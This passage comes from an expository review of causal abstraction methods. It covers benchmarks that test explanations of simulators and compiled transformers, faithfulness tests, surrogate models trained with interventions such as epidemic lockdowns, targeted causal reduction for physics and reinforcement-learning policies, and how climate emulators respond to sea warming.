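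Several other measures, including Sobol indices, gave high errors even to right explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that they often calculated the Sobol indices from too few runs, so the benchmark doesn't show that these indices are uninformative. Two measures of how sensitive an explanation is to its own parameters weren't independent of the CAE, the best-performing measure, because they are built from a version of it. They also failed to produce scores on most systems.

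A researcher with a single explanation also needs to know what counts as a low error. Méloux and colleagues put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and required an error of at most 0.10 for a right explanation and at least 0.15 for a wrong one. They chose these limits after seeing the scores, so the limits may work less well on new systems.

### Six mistakes that ordinary runs don't reveal

Méloux and colleagues also designed six small experiments in which a wrong explanation is particularly hard to detect. One has a wrong intermediate variable. The low-level model is

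$$m := 2x, \qquad z := m + 3,$$

and the wrong explanation is

$$m := 3x, \qquad z := \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3.$$

For $x = 4$, $L$ gives $m = 8$ and $z = 11$, while $H$ gives $m = 12$ and $z = 11$. Both models give the same final output $z$ for every $x$, so a mean squared error that compares only $z$ is zero. If a tester sets $m$ to 6 in both models, $L$ gives $z = 9$ and $H$ gives $z = 7$.

IIA does not detect this mistake. Suppose the base input is 4 and the source input is 1. In $L$, the swap replaces $m = 8$ with $m = 2$, so $z = 5$. In $H$, it replaces $m = 12$ with $m = 3$, and $z$ is again 5. Each model receives a value from its own source run, so the different scales of $m$ do not affect the comparison.

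Whether this $H$ is wrong depends on $\tau$. The benchmark requires $m$ to have the same value in both models, but if $\tau$ could multiply $m$ by 1.5, the match would be exact. If $m$ is a number of animals in a simulator, an explanation that gives 12 instead of 8 is wrong. An activation in a neural network has no agreed unit, so IIA's tolerance seems reasonable there.

Another experiment has a hidden path. The explanation is a chain in which $m$ copies $x$ and $y$ copies $m$. In the low-level model, however,

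$$y := m \lor (a \oplus b).$$

$y$ is 1 if $m$ is 1 or if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. The explanation leaves $a$ and $b$ unmapped. While both are 0, $y$ equals $m$, and a tester can set $x$ and $m$ to anything without finding a disagreement. But if the tester sets $m = 0$ and $a = 1$, $L$ gives $y = 1$ while $H$ still gives 0.

Setting both $a$ and $b$ to 1 hides the path again, so the tester has to vary them independently. If $m$, $a$ and $b$ are each set by a coin toss, the models disagree when $m = 0$ and $a \neq b$, which happens in a quarter of the tests.

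The usual test of a circuit could miss this path. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, describes the test as replacing everything outside the circuit with zeros, averages or resampled values. If $a$ and $b$ are 0 in every ordinary run, all of these replacements leave them at 0, provided the resampled values come from those runs. The CAE finds the path because it gives $a$ and $b$ values they don't normally take.

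The other four experiments are:

- **A hidden resource.** In the predator-prey model, an unmapped resource $r$ multiplies the final number of prey by $1 + \gamma r$. If $\gamma = 0.5$, raising $r$ from 0 to 1 increases the number of prey by half, while $H$ predicts no change.
- **A false mediator.** In $L$, $x$ separately causes $m = 2x + 1$ and $y = 3x + 2$. $H$ claims that $m$ causes $y$, through $y = 1.5m + 0.5$. For $x = 2$ both models give $y = 8$, but if a tester sets $m$ to 1, $L$ still gives 8 and $H$ gives 2.
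- **A missing cause.** This is the reverse case, in which $m$ really does cause $y$ and $H$ claims that only $x$ does. With $x = 2$ and $m$ set to 1, $L$ gives 2 and $H$ gives 8.
- **A state that never occurs.** The middle variable can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but ordinary inputs only ever make it 0 or 2. The wrong explanation is mistaken only about what would happen if it were 1.

For each experiment, Méloux and colleagues calculated every measure 100 times on the right explanation and 100 times on the wrong one. They counted a measure as detecting the mistake if its two sets of scores differed significantly.

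| Mistake | IIA | CAE without the faithfulness test | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden resource | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Hidden path | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Wrong intermediate variable | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| False mediator | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Missing cause | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| State that never occurs | Caught | Caught | Caught |

No observational, functional or information-theoretic measure caught the mistakes consistently. Both the top-down and the bottom-up CAE caught all six.

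Two of the IIA results are puzzling. IIA should catch the missing cause, because swapping in $m = 1$ from a run with $x = 0$ changes $y$ in $L$ but not in $H$. And if every swapped value comes from an ordinary run, IIA shouldn't catch the state that never occurs. The reported results may reflect details of the implementation, such as the noise on every variable, more than IIA itself.

The faithfulness test also has a drawback. In the experiment with the state that never occurs, it sometimes pushed $L$ into unusual states, which raised the error of the right explanation. The CAE still detected the mistake, but it needed more interventions than the version without the test.

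The significance test is also easier than the task researchers normally face. It checks whether a measure gives different scores to a right and a wrong explanation, but someone studying a new system has no right explanation to compare with.

### How far a gas law holds

In the gas study, Méloux and colleagues varied the conditions to see where two explanations stop working. The low-level model simulates 128 particles that attract each other at moderate distances and repel each other when very close. The ideal gas law ignores these forces. In the simulation's units, it predicts a pressure of

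$$P = \rho T,$$

where $\rho$ is the number of particles per unit of volume and $T$ is the temperature. At the study's starting point, $\rho = 0.05$ and $T = 3.418$, the predicted pressure is 0.171. Halving the volume should double it. The Van der Waals equation adds corrections for the particles' attraction ($a$) and size ($b$):

$$\big(P + a\rho^2\big)\Big(\frac{1}{\rho} - b\Big) = T.$$

Neither equation specifies which quantities are causes. In a sealed box, an experimenter sets the volume and temperature and the pressure follows. With a movable piston, the experimenter can set the pressure and temperature, and the volume follows. Méloux and colleagues treat each case as a separate causal model. They add a third, less natural case in which a controller adjusts the temperature to reach a chosen pressure and volume. These are the top-down errors at low density:

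| What the model predicts | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Volume | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| Temperature | 0.028 | 0.044 |

All six errors are below the limit of 0.10, so both laws pass. Méloux and colleagues describe the Van der Waals equation as slightly better in most conditions, but in these results it is better only for pressure. Each error comes from ten samples, so the small differences may be due to chance.

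The differences become clearer when pressure is the outcome and the density rises. The ideal gas law's error grows steadily from the start, while the Van der Waals equation's error stays below 0.05 for much longer. Above a density of about 0.45, both errors are close to 1, the worst possible score.

The errors also depend on temperature. Below 1.0, the particles cluster together, and both laws have errors of about 0.8. The ideal gas law does best between 3.25 and 3.75, which fits the theoretical prediction that the effects of attraction and repulsion cancel out at about 3.42. Above 4.0, both errors are below 0.1.

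Méloux and colleagues also changed the ideal gas law, making pressure proportional to $T^\alpha$. The CAE was close to zero at the correct value, $\alpha = 1$, and rose to about 0.7 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.42 at $\alpha = 1.5$. So the CAE roughly measures how wrong an explanation is, which makes it useful for comparing candidates.

Averaging the ideal gas law's error over a wide range of densities would hide where the law works. If half of a tester's interventions used a density of 0.05 and half used densities above 0.45, the average error would be about 0.5, although the law is good at low density and useless at high density.

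### Reasons for caution

The CAE's designers also chose the systems, the right explanations and the mistakes. Two of the six experiments depend on unmapped variables, and the CAE was the measure designed to alter them. Its success there confirms that the faithfulness test works as intended, but the comparison with other measures is not neutral. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their choices are debatable and suggest that future versions include other people's systems and perhaps blind evaluations. They released the benchmark and the code for all the measures, so others can add both.

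Outside those two experiments, the benchmark hardly exercises the faithfulness test, because most of the systems have no unmapped variables. The only exceptions are the adder and the gene network, according to one passage in the paper's appendix, but according to another, the adder has none either. In the gene network, the unmapped variables are outputs in two cells that $H$ doesn't mention, and overwriting them can hardly affect the outputs that $H$ predicts.

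Most systems have no unmapped variables partly because Méloux and colleagues put many of the omitted variables in a separate category, "internal". For example, the wires between an adder's inputs and outputs are internal. They carry the signal, so overwriting them would change the sum even if $H$ were right, and the faithfulness test therefore doesn't overwrite them. This is sensible for an adder, whose design is public, but in a poorly understood system, labelling $a$ and $b$ as internal would hide the extra path from the test. The strict definition of constructive abstraction doesn't exempt internal variables.

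Many of the maps are also very simple. The gas simulator calculates pressure, volume and temperature from its particles, and $\tau$ passes these three numbers on unchanged. The maps for the predator-prey model, the magnet and the 6502 work the same way. These systems test whether $H$ predicts the effects of interventions, but not whether a measure works with a complicated map, such as the rotations that researchers use on neural networks.

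All the high-level models are deterministic, so the benchmark doesn't test the measures on an $H$ that has random draws of its own. A deterministic $H$ also can't match individual runs of one broken version of the predator-prey model, in which the animals breed at random but at the right average rate. Its equations may still describe the causes of population growth correctly. Eight of the ten systems have a broken version that only adds noise to $L$. A measure that rejects these versions has detected poor predictions, which may not be due to wrong causes.

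### Networks built to have a known mechanism

The only neural network in the benchmark is a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Its weights come from a compiler rather than from training. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced the compiler in *Tracr* to give researchers networks with a known mechanism. A person writes a short program in a language called RASP, and the compiler turns operations on a single position into feedforward layers and operations that move information between positions into attention heads.

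One of their programs sorts numbers. For each number, it counts how many of the others are smaller, so 30, 10 and 20 get counts of 2, 0 and 1. It then moves each number to the position given by its count, with 0 as the first position. In the compiled network, the first attention layer and the feedforward layer after it compute the counts, and the second attention layer moves the numbers.

The transformer in the benchmark only does the counting, for three numbers from 1 to 5. Méloux and colleagues map only its input numbers and output ranks to $H$, so their tests of the right explanation never intervene on anything in between. The transformer is therefore a weak test of whether the CAE can judge explanations of a network's internal workings.

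There are only $5^3 = 125$ possible inputs, so a tester could also check all of them instead of a sample. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a way to get the same certainty for some larger cases. A solver, a program for logical and mathematical constraints, checks whether a small circuit makes the same decision as a symbolic program on every input in a stated range. If the decisions differ on any input, the solver can return a counterexample.

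Compiled transformers are also unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share the same directions, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 transformers to carry out known mechanisms. For 85 of them, the mechanism comes from a compiled program. For the other, it is a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for the Mary-and-John task.

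An earlier training method rewards a network for giving the right answers and for matching $H$ when interchange interventions change the mapped parts. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the answer when an interchange intervention affects an unmapped part, so the training itself includes a faithfulness test.

A small example shows why this is necessary. Suppose $H$ outputs $3x + 2$, and a network has three nodes that hold $3x$, $x$ and $-x$. The network adds the three values and 2. Only the first node is mapped. If $x$ is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping the first node gives $15 + 1 - 1 + 2 = 17$, which matches $H$. The IIA is perfect because the other two nodes cancel out. But swapping only the second node gives $3 + 5 - 1 + 2 = 9$ instead of 5, so the second node does affect the output. If one swap changed the second and third nodes together, they would still cancel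 out and the test would miss the problem.

When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the penalty, some parts outside the intended circuit had large effects on the answer, even though IIA on the validation data was perfect. With the penalty, swapping those parts had little or no effect. This is good evidence for faithfulness tests, and it comes from a separate team working on networks trained by gradient descent.

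Even these networks may not have exactly the intended mechanism. Gupta and colleagues found that only the parts in the circuit mattered when they replaced activations with their averages, but other parts also mattered when they set activations to zero, possibly because a part outside the circuit can contribute a constant. If a node adds its value to a sum and that value is always 2, swapping it between runs changes nothing, but zeroing it lowers the sum by 2. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

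Researchers can also use networks with known mechanisms to compare methods for finding circuits. Two such methods are ACDC, which removes connections and checks the effect, and Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts to keep. Earlier comparisons, based mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between them. On 16 of the new networks, ACDC was clearly better at finding the true connections.

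In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a method to recognise the connections in known circuits and tested it on 16 networks it had not seen. One version of Subnetwork Probing was worse than their method at finding the true connections but better at preserving the network's behaviour. A circuit that scores well on faithfulness, which measures how well it preserves behaviour, may therefore leave out connections that the network uses.

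In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used the networks to grade explanations written in words. They labelled the roles of all 163 components in 84 of the circuits, then had language models propose a role for each component and test it by intervention. The best model for each task chose the right general role, out of five, for 79% of the components and correctly described what the whole circuit did in 83% of cases. Detailed descriptions of the components were less accurate, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. Weak test plans, code errors and unresolved hypotheses caused more of the stronger models' failures than poor initial ideas did.

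The collection is less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 49 of the same 84 networks, one because it was defective and 48 because their circuits duplicated those of 8 others. The networks are also tiny, and each performs only one task. Making more is difficult. When Tan and colleagues tried the same training on 30 more programs, one took too long to compile and 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour, which left 8. They know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary trained transformer.

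## Can a surrogate learned from simulation runs be trusted about interventions?

The high-level models in the benchmark came from people who already knew the physics, ecology or chip design. A surrogate learned from simulation runs gets information about interventions only from those runs and from any equations its designers build in. Suppose an engineer records thousands of simulated epidemics in which the infection rate stays constant throughout. A neural network can learn to predict such epidemics accurately, but nothing in the data shows what happens if the rate drops to zero in the second week.

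Dyer and colleagues add runs with such changes to the training data, and measure how much worse a surrogate does without them.

### Training the surrogate and the intervention map together

Comparing a surrogate $H$ with a simulator $L$ requires an abstraction map $\tau$ for states and a map $\omega$ for interventions. Dyer and colleagues assume the modeller supplies $\tau$, because policymakers usually know which totals they care about. For the grid epidemic, $\tau$ counts the susceptible, infected and recovered people at each step.

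The right $\omega$ is harder to know in advance. In the grid, $\alpha$ is the chance of catching the disease from one infected neighbour, and each person has four neighbours. The standard epidemic equations also have an infection rate, but they describe a population in which everybody mixes with everybody. A value of 0.3 therefore means different things in the two models. Dyer and colleagues use a small neural network with weights $\phi$ to translate the grid's three rates into the surrogate's, and train it together with the surrogate's own parameters, $\psi$. They look for the values that minimise

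$$\mathbb{E}_{i\sim\Pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\Big(\tau\big(P_L^{do(i)}\big)\;\Big\|\;P_{H_\psi}^{do(\omega_\phi(i))}\Big)\Big],$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two routes around the earlier diagram, averaged over the intervention distribution $\Pi$. The KL divergence is the average, over results $y$ of the simulator, of $\log p_L(y) - \log p_H(y)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\phi$ or $\psi$, so the training only has to make the simulator's results as probable as possible under the surrogate. It works as follows:

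1. Draw an intervention from $\Pi$, run the simulator under it, translate the result with $\tau$, and store the intervention with the result. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Take a batch of 50 stored pairs. For each, translate the intervention with $\omega_\phi$ and calculate the probability that the surrogate gives to the stored result.
3. Adjust $\phi$ and $\psi$ by gradient descent to raise those probabilities. Continue with new batches until the error on separate validation runs stops falling.

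The method only needs the simulator's results, so the simulator doesn't have to be written as a structural causal model. But the surrogate needs probabilities that a computer can calculate and differentiate.

Because the method minimises an average, the surrogate may still be badly wrong about an unlikely intervention. Dyer and colleagues prove a bound on how often large divergences can occur. The simulator's probabilities are unknown, so they base the bound on the average of $-\log p_H(y)$ instead of the average divergence. This average is larger because it also includes the simulator's own randomness. In the epidemic study, the best surrogate's average on new runs was about 1,990, so the bound only restricts divergences above that figure, and a surrogate that far from the simulator would be useless. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

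### The lockdown study

Dyer and colleagues tried three kinds of surrogate on the grid epidemic. One consists of the standard equations for the shares of people who are susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and recovered ($R$):

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \tilde\gamma R - \tilde\alpha I S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \tilde\alpha I S - \tilde\beta I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \tilde\beta I - \tilde\gamma R.$$

The tildes mark the surrogate's own rates for infection, recovery and loss of immunity. A random draw then turns the shares into whole numbers of people. This surrogate has no parameters of its own to learn, so training adjusts only the intervention map. The second surrogate is a recurrent neural network, which takes the rates as input one step at a time and has no built-in epidemiology. The third is a hybrid in which a recurrent network takes the output of the equations as input and corrects it.

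Dyer and colleagues trained each surrogate in two ways. In the first, every training run had its own starting share of infected people and its own rates, which stayed constant throughout the run. In the second, the training runs also included lockdowns, which began between steps 5 and 10, lasted five steps, and set the infection rate to zero. They call the training without lockdowns "observational", but it too set the starting share and the rates by intervention. So the study compares training on one kind of intervention with training on two, and the gap might be wider for a surrogate trained on runs without any interventions.

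The tests used 1,000 new runs that included lockdowns, and a separate set of runs without any. These are the median errors over five repeats, measured as the mean squared difference between the surrogate's curves and the simulator's:

| Surrogate | Tests with lockdowns: trained with them | Tests with lockdowns: trained without | Tests without lockdowns: trained with them | Tests without lockdowns: trained without |
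|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 0.348 | 4.94 | 0.413 | 0.295 |
| Hybrid | 0.335 | 1.85 | 0.359 | 0.252 |
| Equations only | 0.815 | 2.24 | 1.84 | 0.436 |

Leaving lockdowns out of training multiplied the hybrid's error on the lockdown tests by 5.5 and the network's by 14. The built-in equations seem to have protected the hybrid somewhat, but not nearly enough.

Training with lockdowns also made the hybrid less accurate on runs without them, raising its error from 0.252 to 0.359. Dyer and colleagues describe this loss as minor and suggest that the version trained without lockdowns had overfitted to such runs. Another likely reason is that both versions had 1,000 training runs, so the one trained with lockdowns was trained on fewer runs without them. Training the hybrid with lockdowns is still clearly worthwhile if it will be used to predict their effects. This is less clear for the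 equations alone, because their error without lockdowns rose from 0.436 to 1.84. The equations assume that everybody mixes, which is false on a grid, and they have no parameters to correct for this, so a single translation of the rates apparently can't fit runs both with and without lockdowns.

The surrogate needed lockdowns in its training data even though its equations already imply that nobody catches the disease when $\tilde\alpha = 0$, probably because runs with constant rates don't determine the translation well. Doubling all three rates in the equations leaves the long-run shares of susceptible, infected and recovered people unchanged, so this error would show only in the early part of each run. But it would make infections decline twice as fast in a lockdown. A surrogate with the right causal structure can therefore still predict an intervention's effects wrongly because the training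 data left its parameters uncertain.

The errors also changed how the surrogates ranked policies. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than no lockdown. In five repeats, the network trained without lockdowns never ranked "no lockdown" as the worst option, and once ranked it as the best. In an example with a lockdown at step 7, the hybrid trained without lockdowns predicted that infections would rise temporarily and then return to roughly the course of an epidemic with no lockdown. None of the surrogates trained with lockdowns ranked "no lockdown" as the best option, and all of them ranked it as the worst in every repeat except the equations, which failed to do so in two of five. Dyer and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks should check whether a surrogate puts the options in the right order. This seems a good idea, because a small error that reverses two options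 matters more to a policymaker than a large error that affects all options equally.

Training with the intervention also improved accuracy in their second study, though by less. The simulator contains grass, sheep and wolves, and the intervention introduces bears, which eat both animals, at a chosen time. Training with the intervention reduced the network's error from 330 to 165 and the hybrid's from 223 to 179. The equations-only surrogate's error fell from about 20,200 to 4,200 but was still far higher than the others'. The hybrid did best in the epidemic study but came second here, so built-in equations help only if they describe the system well.

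In both studies, the test interventions came from the same distribution as the training interventions. The good scores therefore apply to single five-step lockdowns that begin between steps 5 and 10. They don't measure how accurate the surrogate would be for two lockdowns, a twenty-step lockdown, or a mask rule that halves the infection rate for a week.

The surrogates are also only about three times as fast as the simulator. Each surrogate run saves two-thirds of the time a simulator run takes, so a user needs about 1,500 surrogate runs to make up the time spent on the 1,000 training runs. The saving could be larger for a slower simulator.

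### Learning the causes of one outcome

Dyer and colleagues choose the high-level variables themselves. In *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023) use a method called targeted causal reduction, in which they choose only the outcome they want to explain and learn its causes during training.

It uses shifts, which are gentler than the interventions in the lockdown study. A shift leaves a variable's equation in place and adds a small number to the result, so $X := f(\ldots)$ becomes $X := f(\ldots) + i$. A tester can therefore disturb every variable in the same run. If the tester fixed every variable at a chosen value, the later settings would hide the effects of the earlier ones. Shifts also suit physical simulators, where a push changes an object's velocity without cancelling the motion it already had.

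With a single cause, the high-level model is

$$Z := U_Z + \omega(i), \qquad Y := aZ + b + U_Y.$$

$Y$ is the chosen outcome, $Z$ is the cause the method has to find, $a$ and $b$ are numbers to learn, and $U_Z$ and $U_Y$ are independent random draws. $\tau$ calculates $Z$ as a weighted sum of the simulator's variables, and $\omega$ calculates the shift in $Z$ as a weighted sum of the low-level shifts.

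The objective is again the average KL divergence between the translated results of $L$ and the results of $H$, but training now also learns the part of $\tau$ that defines $Z$. The divergence splits into two parts. The first measures whether $Z$ moves as $\omega$ predicts, and the second measures whether $Y$ depends on $Z$ in the same way under every intervention. A constant $Z$ would easily satisfy the first part but would usually fail the second, because interventions in $H$ can affect $Y$ only through $Z$, and $Y$ would still change while $Z$ stayed the same.

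The two maps differ for a chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$ in which each variable copies the one before it and adds some noise. The method gives $X_3$ a weight of 1 in $\tau$ and the other two a weight of 0, because $Y$ depends directly only on $X_3$, so measuring $X_3$ is enough to predict $Y$. In $\omega$ all three have a weight of 1, because shifting any of them shifts $Y$ by the same amount. If a tester shifts $X_1$ by 0.5 and $X_3$ by 0.2, then $\omega$ gives $0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7$, and $Y$ does rise by 0.7.

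Kekić and colleagues prove that the single-cause answer is unique, apart from the scale of $Z$, if the simulator is linear with Gaussian noise, the outcome does not feed back into its causes, and the shifts are varied enough. Real simulators are rarely linear with Gaussian noise, but the method can still search for the best approximation. To keep the calculation manageable, it compares only the means, variances and correlations of the two distributions.

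In Kekić and colleagues' most convincing experiment, the right answer is known from physics. Four objects of different mass move on a plane, connected by springs. The shifts are random changes to each object's velocity, and the outcome is the speed of the system's centre of mass in a diagonal direction. The springs make the individual paths complicated, but the forces between the objects cancel, so the outcome depends only on the total momentum. Kekić and colleagues set the method to find two causes. It found the horizontal and vertical motion of the centre of mass, with weights in $\omega$ proportional to the masses. This is correct because changing the velocity of a 3 kg object adds three times as much momentum as the same change to a 1 kg object.

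In another experiment, a ball starts in the left of two valleys, loses speed to friction, and comes to rest in either valley. The ball's position just before the end is the best predictor of where it stops. The method instead put most of its weight on the velocity and position around the time when the ball either crosses the hump or fails to, which is when a push affects which valley it ends in. This is a useful explanation of why the ball ended up on the right. The model is cruder as a forecast. The ball stops in one of two places, but the high-level model has a Gaussian outcome with a single peak, so it must give some probability to positions where the ball never stops.

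Each reduction explains only one outcome. The model of the springs gives no information about how the objects vibrate, and explaining that would require a new reduction with a different $Y$. The method also needs many simulator runs, which Kekić and colleagues list as an obstacle for large simulators.

### Explaining a learned policy

*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a combination of simulator and neural network. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward, and the rule it learns is called its policy. The low-level model is a whole episode, including the states of the environment, the network's actions and the rewards. The intervention adds a small random number to each action before the environment receives it, and the outcome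 is the total reward.

Weighted sums are too simple because the best value of a variable is often in the middle of its range. The new version replaces each weight with a smooth curve, so a joint angle at step 90 might raise the predicted reward near 45 degrees and lower it elsewhere. $Z$ is the sum of the curves' values over all variables and steps. The result is still readable because it fits on a chart with time on one axis and the variable's value on the other. Flexible curves can also give $Z$ a distribution with several peaks but the right mean and variance, so training includes a penalty that keeps $Z$ close to a Gaussian.

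The first task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The researchers studied two trained policies, shifting the motor's torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and using the reward from the remaining steps as the outcome. With their method, they found that policy A's episodes went better when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung anticlockwise. The task is symmetrical, so this difference is a flaw in the policy. Comparing average rewards for the two kinds of start confirmed the difference. That comparison is as good as an experiment, even though nobody intervened on the starting position, because the environment draws it at random.

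For policy B, $\omega$ indicated that more negative torque would improve the reward. Recorded episodes showed that this was because the policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then spun it through a full turn to recover. The older linear method also found this problem, but it missed the flaw in policy A because a linear weight can only indicate whether a larger angle is better or worse on average, and cannot separate two groups of paths.

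The second task was table tennis, played by a simulated robot arm with air-powered muscles. Reward was high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low when the arm swung forward too early. Balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table, or bounced close to the net, were harder to return. The researchers checked this against the positions of 400 balls that the robot had missed and found a matching pattern.

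The finding about early swings is less secure than the one about difficult balls. A ball gun launches the balls regardless of what the robot does, but the swing's timing depends partly on the ball. An awkward ball might cause both an early swing and a miss. The random shifts help separate the effect of the timing from the effect of the ball, but a more direct test would be to delay the swing on the same balls and measure the reward.

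Kekić and colleagues also prove a uniqueness result for the nonlinear method. The result assumes an exact match under shifts of every size to every variable that could be a cause. In both tasks they shifted only the actions, not the states, so the result doesn't cover the charts they obtained. Their tests on ten artificial models do meet the result's conditions, and in those tests the method recovered the known answer.

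The charts show only how small departures from the policy affect the reward, because the researchers chose the largest shifts that did not seriously damage the policy's performance. A completely different way of swinging the pendulum could follow other rules. Each analysis also needed ten million episodes, 100 for each of 100,000 different interventions. Collecting them took about 150 hours of processor time for each pendulum policy and 3,400 hours for table tennis.

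### Climate emulators and carbon dioxide

Climate emulators are models, usually neural networks, that learn from weather records how the atmosphere changes. They run hundreds of times faster than physics-based climate models. Their training data contain no deliberate interventions, because nobody can rerun the last forty years with less carbon dioxide. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, notes that emulators are typically trained to predict the weather a few days ahead, and concludes that success on the historical record is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a climate model.

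In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) organised a joint test of eight emulators from six groups. The groups trained them on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2014. The emulators then simulated the atmosphere up to 2024 from observed sea temperatures and sea ice. In further runs, the organisers made the whole sea surface 2°C or 4°C warmer than observed, and the training data contain no such warming.

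The emulators simulated the historical climate about as well as a conventional model, though some warmed too little. Their predictions diverged when the seas were made warmer. There is no correct answer to compare them with, only the range of plausible results from physics-based models. Henn and colleagues had expected large errors in these runs, and caution that such errors may not reflect how useful an emulator is under near-historical conditions. But if emulators that produce similar historical climates diverge when the seas are warmer, the historical record can't have determined their response to warming.

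Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) ran a more revealing test in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*. Between 1981 and 2014, the land warmed by 0.96°C in ERA5. Sea temperatures and carbon dioxide both rose over that period, so the record alone isn't enough to separate their effects on land temperature, just as the household's logs weren't enough to separate the effects of heaters and cold weather. The researchers therefore ran ACE2-ERA5, an emulator that takes carbon dioxide as an input, with the observed sea temperatures but with carbon dioxide fixed at its average over the training years.

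When only the sea and the ice change and carbon dioxide stays constant, the emulator ACE2-ERA5 produces almost no land warming. Physics-based models produce 0.60°C of land warming when only the sea and the ice change, and 0.90°C with all influences included, so about two-thirds of their warming comes by way of the sea. With its normal inputs, ACE2-ERA5 reproduces the historical warming well, so it would have passed a test on the historical record alone. But someone who used it to study a warmer ocean at constant carbon dioxide would get a badly wrong answer.

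The comparison is imperfect because the physics-based runs fixed all outside influences, including other gases and airborne particles, at pre-industrial levels, whereas the emulator's run fixed only carbon dioxide, and at a higher level. The physics-based models could also be wrong. But the difference between 0.60°C and almost nothing is too large for these problems to explain easily.

NeuralGCM, which calculates large-scale air movements with physical equations and uses a neural network for the rest, performed best. It has no carbon dioxide input. Its runs closely followed the observed land temperatures, which rose by that same 0.96°C, and Baxter and colleagues judge its response to sea temperatures the most consistent with physics-based models of all the emulators. Unlike NeuralGCM, three other emulators had average land temperatures between 0.85°C and 1.1°C too low in the last ten years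 of the test, which the joint test's training data did not include.

The model succeeded on seas warmer than those in its training data, but the change was modest and was historical rather than imposed by an experimenter. If the sea accounts for only 0.60°C of the warming, a model that gets close to 0.96°C from sea temperatures alone has probably attributed some of carbon dioxide's effect to the sea. This doesn't hurt its predictions while sea temperatures and carbon dioxide rise together, as they did in the record, but the model would exaggerate the land's warming if the sea warmed for some other reason.

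Henn and colleagues deliberately left out carbon dioxide because it rises steadily, so an emulator can use it as a clock and memorise when particular events happened, such as major El Niños. But leaving it out makes another shortcut possible. Most of the emulators cool the lower stratosphere, as the real atmosphere did, although the known causes, carbon dioxide and ozone, are not among their inputs. They presumably learned that a warmer sea goes with a colder stratosphere. In the lockdown study, the simple remedy for a gap like this was to run the simulator with lockdowns. Designers of climate emulators can't get such runs from the real atmosphere, but they could get them from physics-based models, and the emulators would then inherit those models' errors.

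### A fast replacement or an explanation

"Surrogate" has two meanings. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, distinguish a fast emulator, which approximates a simulator's outputs, from a simplified, human-readable model, which machine-learning researchers use to explain an opaque one. A single model can be built for both purposes, but success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

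A surrogate used as a fast replacement for a simulator needs to give accurate outputs for the interventions its users will try, but nobody has to understand how it works. It should be tested on new simulator runs that cover those interventions, with a separate score for each kind. If users will choose between options, the test should also check whether the surrogate ranks them in the same order as the simulator. When people search thousands of options for the best one, the search tends to pick those that the surrogate overrates. Running the top few in the original simulator helps catch these errors and takes little computation.

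A surrogate used as an explanation need not be fast, but its inner variables have to stand for something in the simulator and respond as their counterparts do. Tests therefore have to intervene on those variables as well as on the inputs. For example, all three epidemic surrogates calculate the number of infected people at each step from the starting share and the rates so far, so the number at one step has no effect on the number at the next. If a tester cures everybody at step 10, the epidemic in the simulator ends, because people can catch the disease only from infected neighbours, but the surrogates give the same number of infections at step 11 as they would have without the cure.

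The lockdown tests can't reveal this flaw because they change only the rates and the starting share. The flaw may not matter for choosing the date of a lockdown, but a model in which today's infections don't cause tomorrow's is not an acceptable explanation of an epidemic. The equations inside two of the surrogates do contain that causal link, in the shares $S$, $I$ and $R$, so a modeller could repair the explanation by mapping the simulator's counts to those shares and testing interventions on them.

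By contrast, targeted causal reduction produces a model of the springs that explains them well, because its two causes and their weights match known physics. The model would be a poor replacement for the simulator, though, because it predicts only a single number.

Palar and colleagues recommend training a fast emulator and then applying explanation tools to it, for example to find out which inputs have the most influence. The emulator's speed makes this practical, because such tools need many runs. But the tools describe the emulator, and their findings hold for the simulator only where the two respond alike. For the epidemic network trained without lockdowns, the tools could accurately show that a lockdown does little to prevent the infections the network predicts. For ACE2-ERA5, they could show that the sea has almost no influence on the land warming the model predicts.

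## What if an intervention creates a state the system would never reach?

An interchange intervention uses values from real runs, but it can combine them in a way that no run would. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations, over all possible inputs, fill a disc of radius 5 around zero. A source run gives (5, 0) and a base run gives (0, 5). Copying the first neuron's value from source to base produces (5, 5), which is about 7.1 from zero and therefore outside the disc. No input puts the layer in that state, so what the network does next may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

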